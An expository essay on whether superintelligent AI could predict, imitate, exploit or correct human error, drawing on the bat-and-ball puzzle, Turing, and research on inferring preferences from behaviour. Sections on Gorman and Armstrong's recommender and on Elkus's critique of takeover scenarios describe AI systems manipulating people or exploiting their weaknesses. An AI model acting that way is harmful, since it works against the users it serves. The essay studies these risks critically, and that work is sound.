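# Whether superintelligent machines could model human stupidity well enough to exploit or correct it

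## What counts as human error, and what it means to model it

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Much of what people fear from such a system, and a fair amount of what they hope for, depends on how well it could model human error. A machine with an accurate model of where its users misread a price or stop checking their sums would be well placed to take their money. It would not necessarily be as well placed to teach them, as a puzzle about a bat and a ball shows.

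The everyday word "stupidity" is too loose to measure. Psychologists work with error, which is a judgement or choice that falls short of a stated standard. The standard has to be set before any behaviour can be called an error. It can be the correct answer to a sum, or it can be the person's own goals. For example, someone who wants to get out of debt makes an error by picking the more expensive of two otherwise identical loans.

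### What "superintelligent" means

The usual definition of a superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes machines that are superhuman in only one domain, such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason.

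No present system meets the definition. Today's language models are much broader than Deep Blue, but their abilities are uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports one attempt to score models against the abilities of a well-educated adult, which gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so these scores are a little dated. The memory gap still matters because a system that retains little about a person has little basis for predicting that person's mistakes. Any claim about superintelligence and human error is therefore an extrapolation, either from argument or from machines that are superhuman only in some areas.

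### Where errors come from

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents when asked. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Bias is error that goes in the same direction across people or occasions, which makes it predictable. The bat-and-ball problem is an almost pure case. In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) revisited two published experiments in which 60.1% and 62.6% of participants answered 10 cents, about a third gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and hardly anyone said anything else. In *Slower is not always better*, a study of response times, 259 of the wrong answers were the intuitive 10 cents and 15 were something else, so an observer who knew only that a person had got the puzzle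 wrong could have predicted their answer about nineteen times in twenty.

Sundh and colleagues think that both groups are calculating. People who answer 5 cents solve the equation

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

and people who answer 10 cents solve

x + 1.00 = 1.10

which is a perfectly good equation for a different question, one in which the bat costs $1.00. The error is a short, exact procedure that anybody could write down.

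Noise is variation in answers to the same question that follows no known pattern. When Sundh and colleagues had people judge the area of an irregular blob by eye, the answers scattered in a rough bell curve, with no tidy wrong answer to find. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did as much as anyone to make bias famous, told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that in many situations he suspected noise of doing more damage than bias. The two add up in a simple way:

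mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a firm's insurance quotes are $300 too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of $400. The typical (root mean square) error is $500, and removing the bias completely would only reduce this to $400. Kahneman's example also came from insurance. Executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was closer to 55%.

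Because that definition of noise depends on what is "known", a better-informed observer may be able to treat as bias what another observer has to treat as noise. A severe judge adds to the noise of a courthouse where her colleagues pass lighter sentences for the same crime, yet anyone who has read her past sentences can predict her severity. How much human inconsistency a very capable system could predict in this way is an open question, and some of it may never be predictable.

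Bias and noise are patterns of error. Ignorance and the limits of attention, memory and time are causes, and any of them can produce either pattern. Ignorance is the lack of a fact or a method. A borrower who has never heard of compound interest, for example, will misjudge a loan however hard he concentrates. When attention fails, the person has the knowledge but does not use it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, describes two well-known errors. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", without noticing that the man in the story was Noah. And after seeing a list of words such as bed, rest, tired and dream, people often report with confidence that "sleep" was on it, though it was not. Andrew Meyer, who has studied the bat-and-ball puzzle with its inventor,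 Shane Frederick, says in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that time pressure greatly reduces the share of people who solve it, while encouraging them to take longer has little effect.

The cause of an error matters to anyone who wants to help, because telling people a fact helps if they didn't know it, but not if they already had it and never considered it.

Psychologists have also disagreed about how many of these errors should count as errors. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's judgments depart from logic and probability theory in systematic ways. Gerd Gigerenzer objected that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, suit everyday life, and that laboratory questions select the unusual cases where they fail. He pointed out that people reason better about "1 in 5 people" than about "20%", which suggests that the wording of the question causes some of the errors.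 Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had always accepted that heuristics usually work, and that many of the errors persist when the question is reworded. The bat-and-ball problem fits both accounts. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 is right for a shopper who knows the total and can see the bat's price tag, but wrong for the question as printed. Gigerenzer's objection is stronger where the right standard is in doubt. Someone who turns down a favourable bet for fear of losing may be making a mistake or may just hate losing, and observers often cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

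### Four abilities

A human model is whatever a system uses, explicitly or not, to predict what people will think or do. The term "modelling human error" tends to cover four abilities: predicting an error, reproducing it, exploiting it and correcting it. A system can have one of them without the others.

Predicting that everyone will say 10 cents would be right about 60% of the time in the experiments that Sundh and colleagues discuss. Doing better takes information about the person. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave the puzzle and two others like it to 3,428 people, most of them American students. All three were solved by 48% of those at MIT but only 5% at the University of Toledo, so even knowing which university someone attends helps. Their earlier answers probably help too, since Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave participants 50 standard and control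 versions of the problem and found that the answers stayed mostly biased from start to finish.

Humans are not good at this prediction themselves. When Frederick asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem, they guessed far too high. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%, while those who had correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because many of them had been drawn to 10 cents before crossing it out.

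Reproducing the error means answering as such a person would, which takes more than giving one wrong number. Frederick's respondents did much better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The bagel costs 12 cents. The structure is identical, but these numbers lead people to compute more. An imitator that always subtracted would answer 24 cents and would be wrong more often than the people it was imitating. A good imitation also has to behave like a person after answering. In one of Meyer and Frederick's experiments, people who were given prices of $100 for a bat and $10 for a ball by the researchers hardly ever claimed that the prices differed by $100. Among people who had produced the same prices themselves, three-quarters tried to argue that they did.

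Exploiting an error may take less understanding than either. Meyer's example is a loan of $100 which the borrower pays back at $10 a month for a year. The $120 total makes the interest look like 20%, but the effective annual rate is 41.3%, because the borrower starts returning the money after a month and on average has only about half of it in hand. A lender can profit from this loan as long as many customers misjudge it, without knowing which ones will or why. The lender could even try a dozen advertisements and keep whichever sold best, without any theory of the mistake.

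Results on the bat-and-ball problem are discouraging for anyone hoping to correct human error. Meyer and Frederick's 2023 paper covers 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants, according to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Nearly half of the online participants answered 10 cents again after being told outright that it was wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two further versions, with the prices changed to dollars. In one, the researchers suggested that people consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still wrote 10. In the other, the researchers stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5 in the blank, and 23% still got it wrong. Some of them may have been joking or not reading. The post's author would have liked to see a version that paid for right answers, though he doubts that money explains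 the result. The other 77% had not necessarily learned anything, since people can type a 5 on request without understanding the problem.

Meyer says that people stopped giving the intuitive answer only when the question was changed so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible result. The researchers could predict this error to the cent and write out the faulty equation behind it, but still failed to talk a large share of people out of it. Evidence that a machine can predict mistakes should not, by itself, count as evidence that it can correct them.

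### Persuasion and manipulation

The lender and the teacher are both trying to change what somebody thinks or does, and they can do it by persuasion or manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, as when an adviser sets out the repayment schedule month by month and shows where the 41.3% comes from. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when a salesman invents a deadline so that the customer has no time to do the sum. Some cases fall in between. "Only $10 a month" is true, but whether it bypasses anyone's judgement depends on what else the advertisement says and how large the print is.

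Manipulation is not always exploitation, and persuasion does not always correct an error. A teacher could manipulate a pupil into writing the right answer, "5 cents", by falsely claiming that everyone else in the class had written it. An adviser who had misunderstood the loan could argue for it openly and in good faith, and leave the borrower worse off. An experiment that records only whether people changed their minds cannot distinguish between these cases.

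### How developers make a language model

Most recent evidence on machines and human error comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it depends on a difference between two stages of their training.

In the first stage of training, developers take a huge quantity of text, most of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Trillions of these steps produce a base model. The procedure rewards matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true, and people write many things that are wrong. If a base model receives the transcript of a school quiz in which the pupils keep falling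 for trick questions, and the next question is the bat-and-ball problem, a good prediction gives a high probability to the wrong answer, "10 cents".

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a step-by-step reasoner. Developers show it examples of good replies, reward replies that human raters prefer, and, for reasoning models, reward correct answers to math and programming problems that a computer can check. A wrong answer such as "10 cents" now reduces the model's reward, even if it is the answer a person would give.

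The bat-and-ball puzzle is a poor test of the outcome, because the puzzle and its solution appear all over the internet and a model can answer correctly from memory. Training rewards a base model for predicting human mistakes, and post-training then pushes its output away from them. Post-training might erase what the base model learned about wrong answers, or it might only stop the assistant from giving them unless asked. Only experiments can settle which happens, and the answer may differ between models.

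## Arguments about whether error is easier to model than to produce

People can make errors without having a model of human error. Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem makes a famous mistake without thinking about how people go wrong. An actor playing that person has a harder job, because the actor must know that the character would say 10 cents and not 9 or 15.

"Producing" an error can mean making a mistake unintentionally or imitating one on demand. Making a mistake unintentionally is always easier than modelling it. Imitating one requires a model, but possibly only a rough one, because an imitator only has to be believable, while a predictor has to say what a particular person will do. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an online essay about language models, illustrates the difference with made-up words. Anyone can invent a string of nonsense words on request,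 but an observer would need extraordinary powers to predict the next one.

### Turing's deliberate mistakes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He considered the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting sums, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

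Turing's sample dialogue appears to contain a humanlike mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the discrepancy, but it results from forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds, a mistake a person might well make. An answer of 348 would also have been wrong, but nobody would have taken it for a person's mistake. Turing expected a fault in the machine to show up as this kind of unsuitable choice of mistake.

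Turing separated errors of functioning, where a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where its output is false. A machine in perfect working order can make errors of conclusion, such as giving a deliberately wrong sum. He also thought that a machine that had learned its skills would be fallible without being coached to make mistakes, because learned processes never give completely certain results. Its errors would then be unintentional, but they would not necessarily occur where people make theirs.

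Turing's imitation game sets a fairly low bar. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine could do that well by making plausible human mistakes and still be unable to predict any actual person's next mistake.

### Why a capable system might model error well

The boldest argument is that a larger mind can simulate a smaller one, including its errors. Turing gave a careful version of this argument for discrete-state machines, which jump between distinct states according to a fixed table of rules. A digital computer given the table can work out what the machine will do next. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate the machine so well that no interrogator could tell them apart. If a human brain is close enough to such a machine, a powerful enough computer could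 imitate a human.

A larger mind has the storage and speed to model a human being, but it also needs a table of the rules that determine the person's behavior, and nobody has one. Turing gave a reason to doubt that such a table can always be worked out by watching people. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. Having a brain enormously more complex than the program would not help the observer much.

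Turing also accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a tiny error in measuring one nerve impulse could make a large difference later. He argued that a digital computer could still imitate such a system without predicting it exactly. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly variable answers. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for π, but it could imitate the analyser's errors by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. An interrogator would then find the two machines very hard to distinguish.

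A system can model systematic errors without simulating a whole brain. Nearly all the wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem, for example, come from the same subtraction. To model those answers, a system needs only the faulty procedure and some idea of who will use it. This works only for errors that come from such a procedure, and the bat-and-ball problem is famous partly because it is such a clear case.

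Records of human error are also abundant in the text that base models learn to predict, but they are incomplete. Writers fix many of their mistakes before anyone else sees them, and published text rarely shows what the writer knew at the time or how tired she was. Such text should therefore be a better guide to which mistakes are common than to when a given person will make one.

A model can describe a flaw without sharing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which errors he will make, and who can play him convincingly on stage without being as error-prone as he is. The essay concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if language models did it by thinking as humans do.

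Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this in a reply to the essay. He also expected such models to think in very unhuman ways and eventually to become much smarter than people. But he thought the training objective didn't settle an important question: whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a human would say. If a model gets its good answers by working out what a capable human would write, it may also reproduce some of that human's blind spots.

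Another commenter pointed out that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. To predict from first principles that someone will answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, a system has to do the wrong subtraction. It can also do the correct calculation and keep the two apart, so it can model the mistake without being fooled by it, but it may need to contain a working copy of the mistake.

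### Why error might resist modelling

Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that there are many ways to fail and only one to succeed, which makes it easy to miss a target and difficult to hit it. He was discussing virtue, but the remark also applies to arithmetic, since Turing's sum has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones. This explains well why people make errors so easily, but it doesn't show that the errors are hard to predict. That depends on how people's answers are distributed, which is hard to infer from the number of possible answers. The bat-and-ball problem also has infinitely many wrong answers, yet nearly everyone who gets it wrong gives the same one. Aristotle's point is stronger where answers do scatter, as they did when Sundh and colleagues asked people to judge the area of a blob.

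A different worry is that stupid behaviour follows no logic. In *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, Cipolla defined a stupid person as one who causes losses to others while gaining nothing and perhaps even incurring a loss. He contrasted this person with the bandit, who takes from others for his own benefit. A rational observer can foresee what a bandit will do because the bandit wants something. The stupid person, according to Cipolla, attacks without a plan, at improbable times and places, catching everyone by surprise.

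Cipolla's essay is at least mostly a joke. Publishers Weekly, reviewing a later edition under the same title, calls it tongue-in-cheek and traces it to a private edition of 1976. The argument is still worth testing because people also make it in earnest, and Cipolla supplies the main objection himself. He says that most people act inconsistently, but that stupid people tend towards "perfect consistency" in everything they do. If that were true, anyone with a record of their past conduct could predict them better than other people. Cipolla shows only that an observer who assumes that people pursue gain will be wrong about those who don't, a problem that an observer can avoid by relying on their record instead.

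His second law, that stupidity is independent of every other characteristic of a person, would be a bigger problem for a predictor because it implies that background information is useless. But the law is false for errors in the sense used here, as the difference in scores between universities on Frederick's puzzles shows.

#### The curse of knowledge

Intelligence might even make error harder to model. Experts often misjudge what novices don't know, and Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) measured the size of this error in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, written at the start of 1980, and asked them to predict each company's earnings for that year. Other participants then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added and guessed the first group's average prediction. They earned money for accurate guesses,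 so they had an incentive to ignore the actual figures.

They couldn't do it. Their guesses fell between the uninformed prediction and the true outcome, a pattern which Camerer and colleagues describe with a simple equation:

guess = w × (informed estimate) + (1 − w) × (uninformed estimate)

The guesser ignores the extra knowledge completely when w is 0 and assumes that everyone else knows it too when w is 1. The report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals and energy company, suggests how w can rise above 0. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and the report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. Those 30 cents look like an obvious clue to a reader who already knows the 1980 figure, but a reader who doesn't know it has much less reason to single them out.

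Telling participants the first group's average after each guess did not reduce the bias. Trading assets whose value depended on that average cut it by about half, apparently because the less biased traders were somewhat more active. Camerer and colleagues report in a footnote that 31 people who were never told the 1980 earnings guessed the first group's predictions without systematic bias, so not knowing the earnings was an advantage in this task.

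If this carried over to superintelligent systems, which would have a great deal of knowledge to set aside, it would be a bad sign for machine teachers. But the mathematics does not require w to be positive. An ideal forecaster who knows everything the novices know, and more, would predict their judgements at least as well as the novices could. The experiment shows that human forecasters fall short of this ideal, but not whether machines do.

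Some current language models have trouble keeping track of what a character does not know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that 11 open-weight models playing characters often revealed facts the characters could not have known, although five of six proprietary models rarely did. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested how well models predict what characters would do given what they knew. The best models scored about 0.7, against 0.92 for humans, and the paper suggests that scaling alone may not close the gap.

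Developers can stop a model from leaking a specific fact by leaving it out of the input. When Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe, the leaks stopped. Camerer's participants could not forget the 1980 earnings on request, but a developer can run a fresh copy of a model that has never seen them. A developer would find it much harder to withhold knowledge that the model learned in training, such as the algebra that a simulated novice has to lack.

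#### People who react

People can also change their behaviour when they find out someone is predicting it. Adam Elkus's 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* gives the example of Uber and Lyft drivers who worked out how the companies' software managed them and colluded to set off price surges. Elkus imagines a would-be machine overlord that builds a system to monitor and control human behaviour, but people respond by behaving differently.

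How serious this problem is depends on what people know about the prediction. A diner who has resolved to order whatever the waiter doesn't predict will defeat any forecast unless the waiter keeps it in a sealed envelope. But a system that acts on its predictions will usually reveal something about them, as the ride companies did every time their software set a price. The drivers' reaction was also easy to understand, because they wanted more money. In Cipolla's terms they were bandits, and a better model could have allowed for their reaction.

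Elkus's larger argument is about friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the obstacles that plans meet in practice. He attacks stories in which an AI with only an internet connection manipulates people into helping it take over. Vladimir Putin had real power and an intelligence service when he planned the invasion of Ukraine, but he was isolated and depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. American public-health bodies had extensive expertise but could not get the public to wear masks. Elkus complains that human unreasonableness only ever helps the machine in these takeover stories, when in real life it is just as likely to wreck the machine's plans.

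Someone who believes those stories could accept all of the examples, because they mostly show failures to control people, which can happen even when prediction is good. An official could have predicted fairly well how many Americans would refuse to wear masks and still had no way to change their minds. Putin's difficulty came partly from bad information. A system with better sources would have less of this problem, although Elkus would answer that much online data is fake.

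The more important reply is that some plans need very little cooperation. Elkus himself quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have stolen huge amounts of money without being physically present. A scammer can write to a million people and ignore everyone who doesn't answer, so the obstinacy of most of them barely hinders him. A mask campaign, by contrast, needs most of the population to cooperate. Friction therefore protects better against elaborate plots than against petty exploitation, and it seriously hinders attempts to correct errors across a whole society. Elkus concedes that his objections do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

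### The noise floor and the misfit

Several of these arguments are about different quantities, and a score for predictions helps to separate them. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what people actually did. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, and q(a) is the probability the model assigned to it, then

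log loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The term −Σ p(a) ln p(a) on the right-hand side is the entropy of the answers. It depends only on the people and is the noise floor, the lowest log loss any model can reach with the information it has. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the true shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match.

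Suppose that 60% of people answer the bat-and-ball question with "10 cents", 30% with "5 cents" and 10% with something else. (These shares are invented, though they are not far from the published ones.) The floor is

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90 nats

A forecaster who solves the puzzle easily and assumes that nearly everyone else will too puts 98% on the right answer and 1% on each of the others, and scores about 3.23. A forecaster who relies on a caricature of human stupidity puts 90% on "10 cents" and 5% on each of the others, and scores about 1.26.

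| Forecast | "10 cents" | "5 cents" | Something else | Log loss | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Half-cursed solver | 30.5% | 64% | 5.5% | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Caricature | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| Solver | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.23 | 2.33 |

The solver, which assumes that everyone is clever, is the best of these at the puzzle but by far the worst at predicting people. The caricature, which assumes that everyone is a fool, correctly predicts the most common answer. It still does worse than a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each answer a one-third chance, because it gives only a 5% chance to an answer that 30% of people give.

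The loss from the curse of knowledge is entirely part of the misfit. The half-cursed solver in the table averages the solver's forecast with the true shares, which corresponds roughly to w = 0.5. It loses 0.24 nats as a result. More intelligence might remove this loss, since it comes from the forecaster rather than the people.

Aristotle's argument, where it works, concerns the floor on log loss. If the 10% who say something else are spread evenly over twenty different amounts, and the model has to predict the exact amount, the floor rises by 0.30 nats to about 1.20. A cleverer system with the same information cannot lower it. Cipolla's argument also concerns the floor if stupid people really are erratic. If they are only irrational, they cause misfit in models that assume rationality, and a model that drops the assumption can do better. Turing's imitation of the differential analyser has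 no misfit, but its log loss would still be about 1.25 nats because it matches the spread of the answers without predicting which answer comes next.

More information lowers the floor. Suppose an earlier question divides the same people into two equal groups. In the first group, 90% say "10 cents", 5% say "5 cents" and 5% say something else. In the second, the shares are 30%, 55% and 15%. The overall shares are unchanged, but a forecaster who knows each person's group has a floor of about 0.68 instead of 0.90. The caricature is a perfect model of the first group. A superintelligent system might be very good at choosing which question to ask, but it would still need people to answer it.

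According to the simulation argument, a system that already has the table would have zero misfit, and the floor would also be zero if the mind were fully deterministic. Turing's small program illustrates the difficulty for a system without the table. Enough of the program's replies would in principle identify it, so failure to predict them counts as misfit, which an unlimited intelligence could eliminate by trying every possible program. If the program's 1,000 units of storage were binary digits, there would be about 10³⁰¹ programs to try, so any system that could be built may be left with some misfit.

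People are harder to forecast when their behaviour changes. If a popular video taught the trick to enough viewers that the shares for "10 cents" and "5 cents" swapped places, the lowest achievable score would stay at 0.90, but a model still using the old shares would score 1.11. Updating the model with a fresh sample of answers would remove most of that gap. It would be harder to keep up with people who changed their answers in response to the forecast, since each updated forecast could prompt another change.

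## Why behaviour alone does not separate mistakes from preferences

Predicting every choice a person will ever make would not be enough to identify which choices were mistakes. An error falls short of a standard, and when that standard is the person's own goals, a system has to work out what those goals are, because it cannot observe them directly. It can infer them from what the person does only if it already has information about how well the person's actions serve them.

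### The lottery ticket

Suppose a man pays $2 for a ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The ticket pays out $1 on average, so he loses an average of $1. He may have misjudged the odds. If he treats the chance as 3 in 1,000, the ticket seems worth $3 to him, and buying it is a mistake. Or he may know the odds and enjoy imagining what he would do with the money. If that enjoyment is worth $1.50 to him, the ticket is worth $2.50 and he is right to buy it.

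Both explanations fit his buying tickets at $2. Raising the price can rule out some specific estimates of what he believes or enjoys, but it can't rule out either kind of explanation. At $2.75, the misinformed buyer would still pay and the daydreamer would not, but a daydreamer who valued the anticipation at $2 would also pay up to $3.

The seller can exploit the buyer without knowing whether he is misinformed or daydreaming, because he makes an average of $1 on every ticket either way and can find the best price by trying a few. An adviser who wants to correct the buyer's mistakes does need to know, because talking a misinformed buyer out of a ticket saves him $1, while talking a daydreamer out of one costs him 50 cents. If she had to decide for him, she should stop him only if she thought the chance that he was misinformed was more than one-third, and she can't work out that chance from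 his purchases.

The adviser can get round the problem here by telling the man the odds and letting him decide. A misinformed buyer who believed her would stop, and a daydreamer would carry on. This works because the possible mistake is about a fact. It would work less well for an example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), in which someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. The smoker may know all the relevant facts, and an observer still has to decide whether the smoking or the wish shows what he wants.

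### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R stands for what the person wants, and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns those wants into actions. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

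p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as they can. The observer knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, and how the world responds to each action. To keep the notation simple, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. The observer has nothing left to learn about the person's behaviour and only has to split it into a planner and a reward. The observer assumes nothing about the planner, which can be any function from rewards to policies.

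The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal. The lottery ticket has at least four such explanations.

| Planner | Reward | Is buying a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Triples the chance of winning, then picks the best option | Money | Yes |
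| Picks the best option | Money and anticipation | No |
| Picks the worst option | Dislikes money and anticipation | Yes, like everything else he does |
| Buys the ticket whatever the reward | Wants nothing | No, because nothing matters to him |

The absurd explanation that the man dislikes money and always acts against his own wishes predicts his purchases exactly as well as the daydreamer explanation, because it negates both his preferences and how he acts on them. Armstrong and Mindermann define the anti-rational planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so applying it to the negated reward gives −p(−R) = p(R), which is the original policy.

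Economists and computer scientists already knew that behaviour doesn't fully reveal goals. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the familiar ambiguity, which exists even when the observer knows the planner. Someone who receives a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving will behave as if there were no bonus, so an observer can't detect it. The ambiguity between planners and rewards is worse than this fairly mild one because it can reverse the observer's conclusion about what the person wants, and watching the person in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

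### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer cannot rule out the odd explanations, which may seem contrived, by preferring the simplest one. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program for a planner-reward pair into a program for the person's policy. The shortest pair therefore can't be much shorter than the policy. But some silly pairs are only slightly longer than the policy, which puts them within a few lines of code of the shortest possible explanation. One combines a planner that always outputs the policy with a reward of zero for everything, so the person has no wants. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to anything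 else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, so the person never makes a mistake.

This remains true even if the most compact description of human behaviour refers to real human goals. A programmer could use that description to generate the behaviour, then attach the silly label to the output with only a little extra code.

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't separate a sensible pair from its negative either, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number beforehand shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions people disagree about, such as which answer to a puzzle about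 gambles is rational.

They argue for the conjecture but could hardly have proved it, because "sensible" has no formal definition. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description, so the results apply only to languages in which operations like negation are short. That restriction seems reasonable, and choosing a language to favour the sensible pair would require already knowing which pair that is.

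People learn what others want all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem does not show that this is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. These let people immediately reject the explanation that the man hates money. They help less in choosing between misjudged odds and a pleasant daydream, where sensible people could disagree.

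A superintelligent system that observed only behaviour would still need such assumptions, because the theorem already assumes an observer that predicts behaviour perfectly.

### A recommender that knows its users' weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what happens when a system exploits people without such a standard. Their recommender picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe what the user enjoys, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe the tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers, and

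probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit from watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else. Tricks make the user more likely to watch but give no benefit.

A recommender that had all ten of the user's numbers achieved a completion rate of about 77%, with an average benefit to the user of about −2.4. Another recommender had the user's preferences too, but always chose the video the user would enjoy most. Its completion rate was only about 46%, with a benefit of about +3. Both systems had information about what the user liked, so the difference came from their objectives.

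Gorman and Armstrong also compared a recommender that started with information only about users' preferences with one that started with information only about their weaknesses. The two were equally good at getting videos watched, but the one that started with weaknesses did more harm at first. The one that started with preferences became worse for users as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn human values directly than to learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour.

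The simulation illustrates this conclusion more than it tests it, since Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which five numbers counted as weaknesses. The formula for watching treats those five and the other five identically, so a recommender could learn all ten from viewing records without distinguishing the two sets. Only the formula for the user's benefit separates them, and viewing records do not contain that formula.

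The problem gets worse when a system can change what people want. If an advertisement makes people buy a product, it may have told them about something they would like, or it may have overridden their judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system rewarded for satisfying inferred preferences could gain by giving people new desires that are easy to satisfy. It might do so even if it assigned a low probability to the new desires being genuine, provided the reward for satisfying them was large enough.

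### The Boltzmann rule

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour, a field known as inverse reinforcement learning, avoid the planner problem by assuming a planner. The most popular choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which people usually pick good options and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total value the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The constant β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

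The rule handles noise well but bias badly. Suppose the lottery buyer cares only about money. Buying a ticket is worth −$1 to him and not buying is worth 0, so with β = 1 the rule predicts that he will buy 27% of the time, and no value of β raises that above 50%. If he buys nine weeks out of ten because he has the odds wrong, an observer using the rule has to conclude that he likes lottery tickets. With β = 1, the observer would infer that a ticket is worth about $2.20 more to him than it costs, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Because the rule assumes that people most often do what they value most, an observer using it will interpret any sufficiently regular mistake as a preference.

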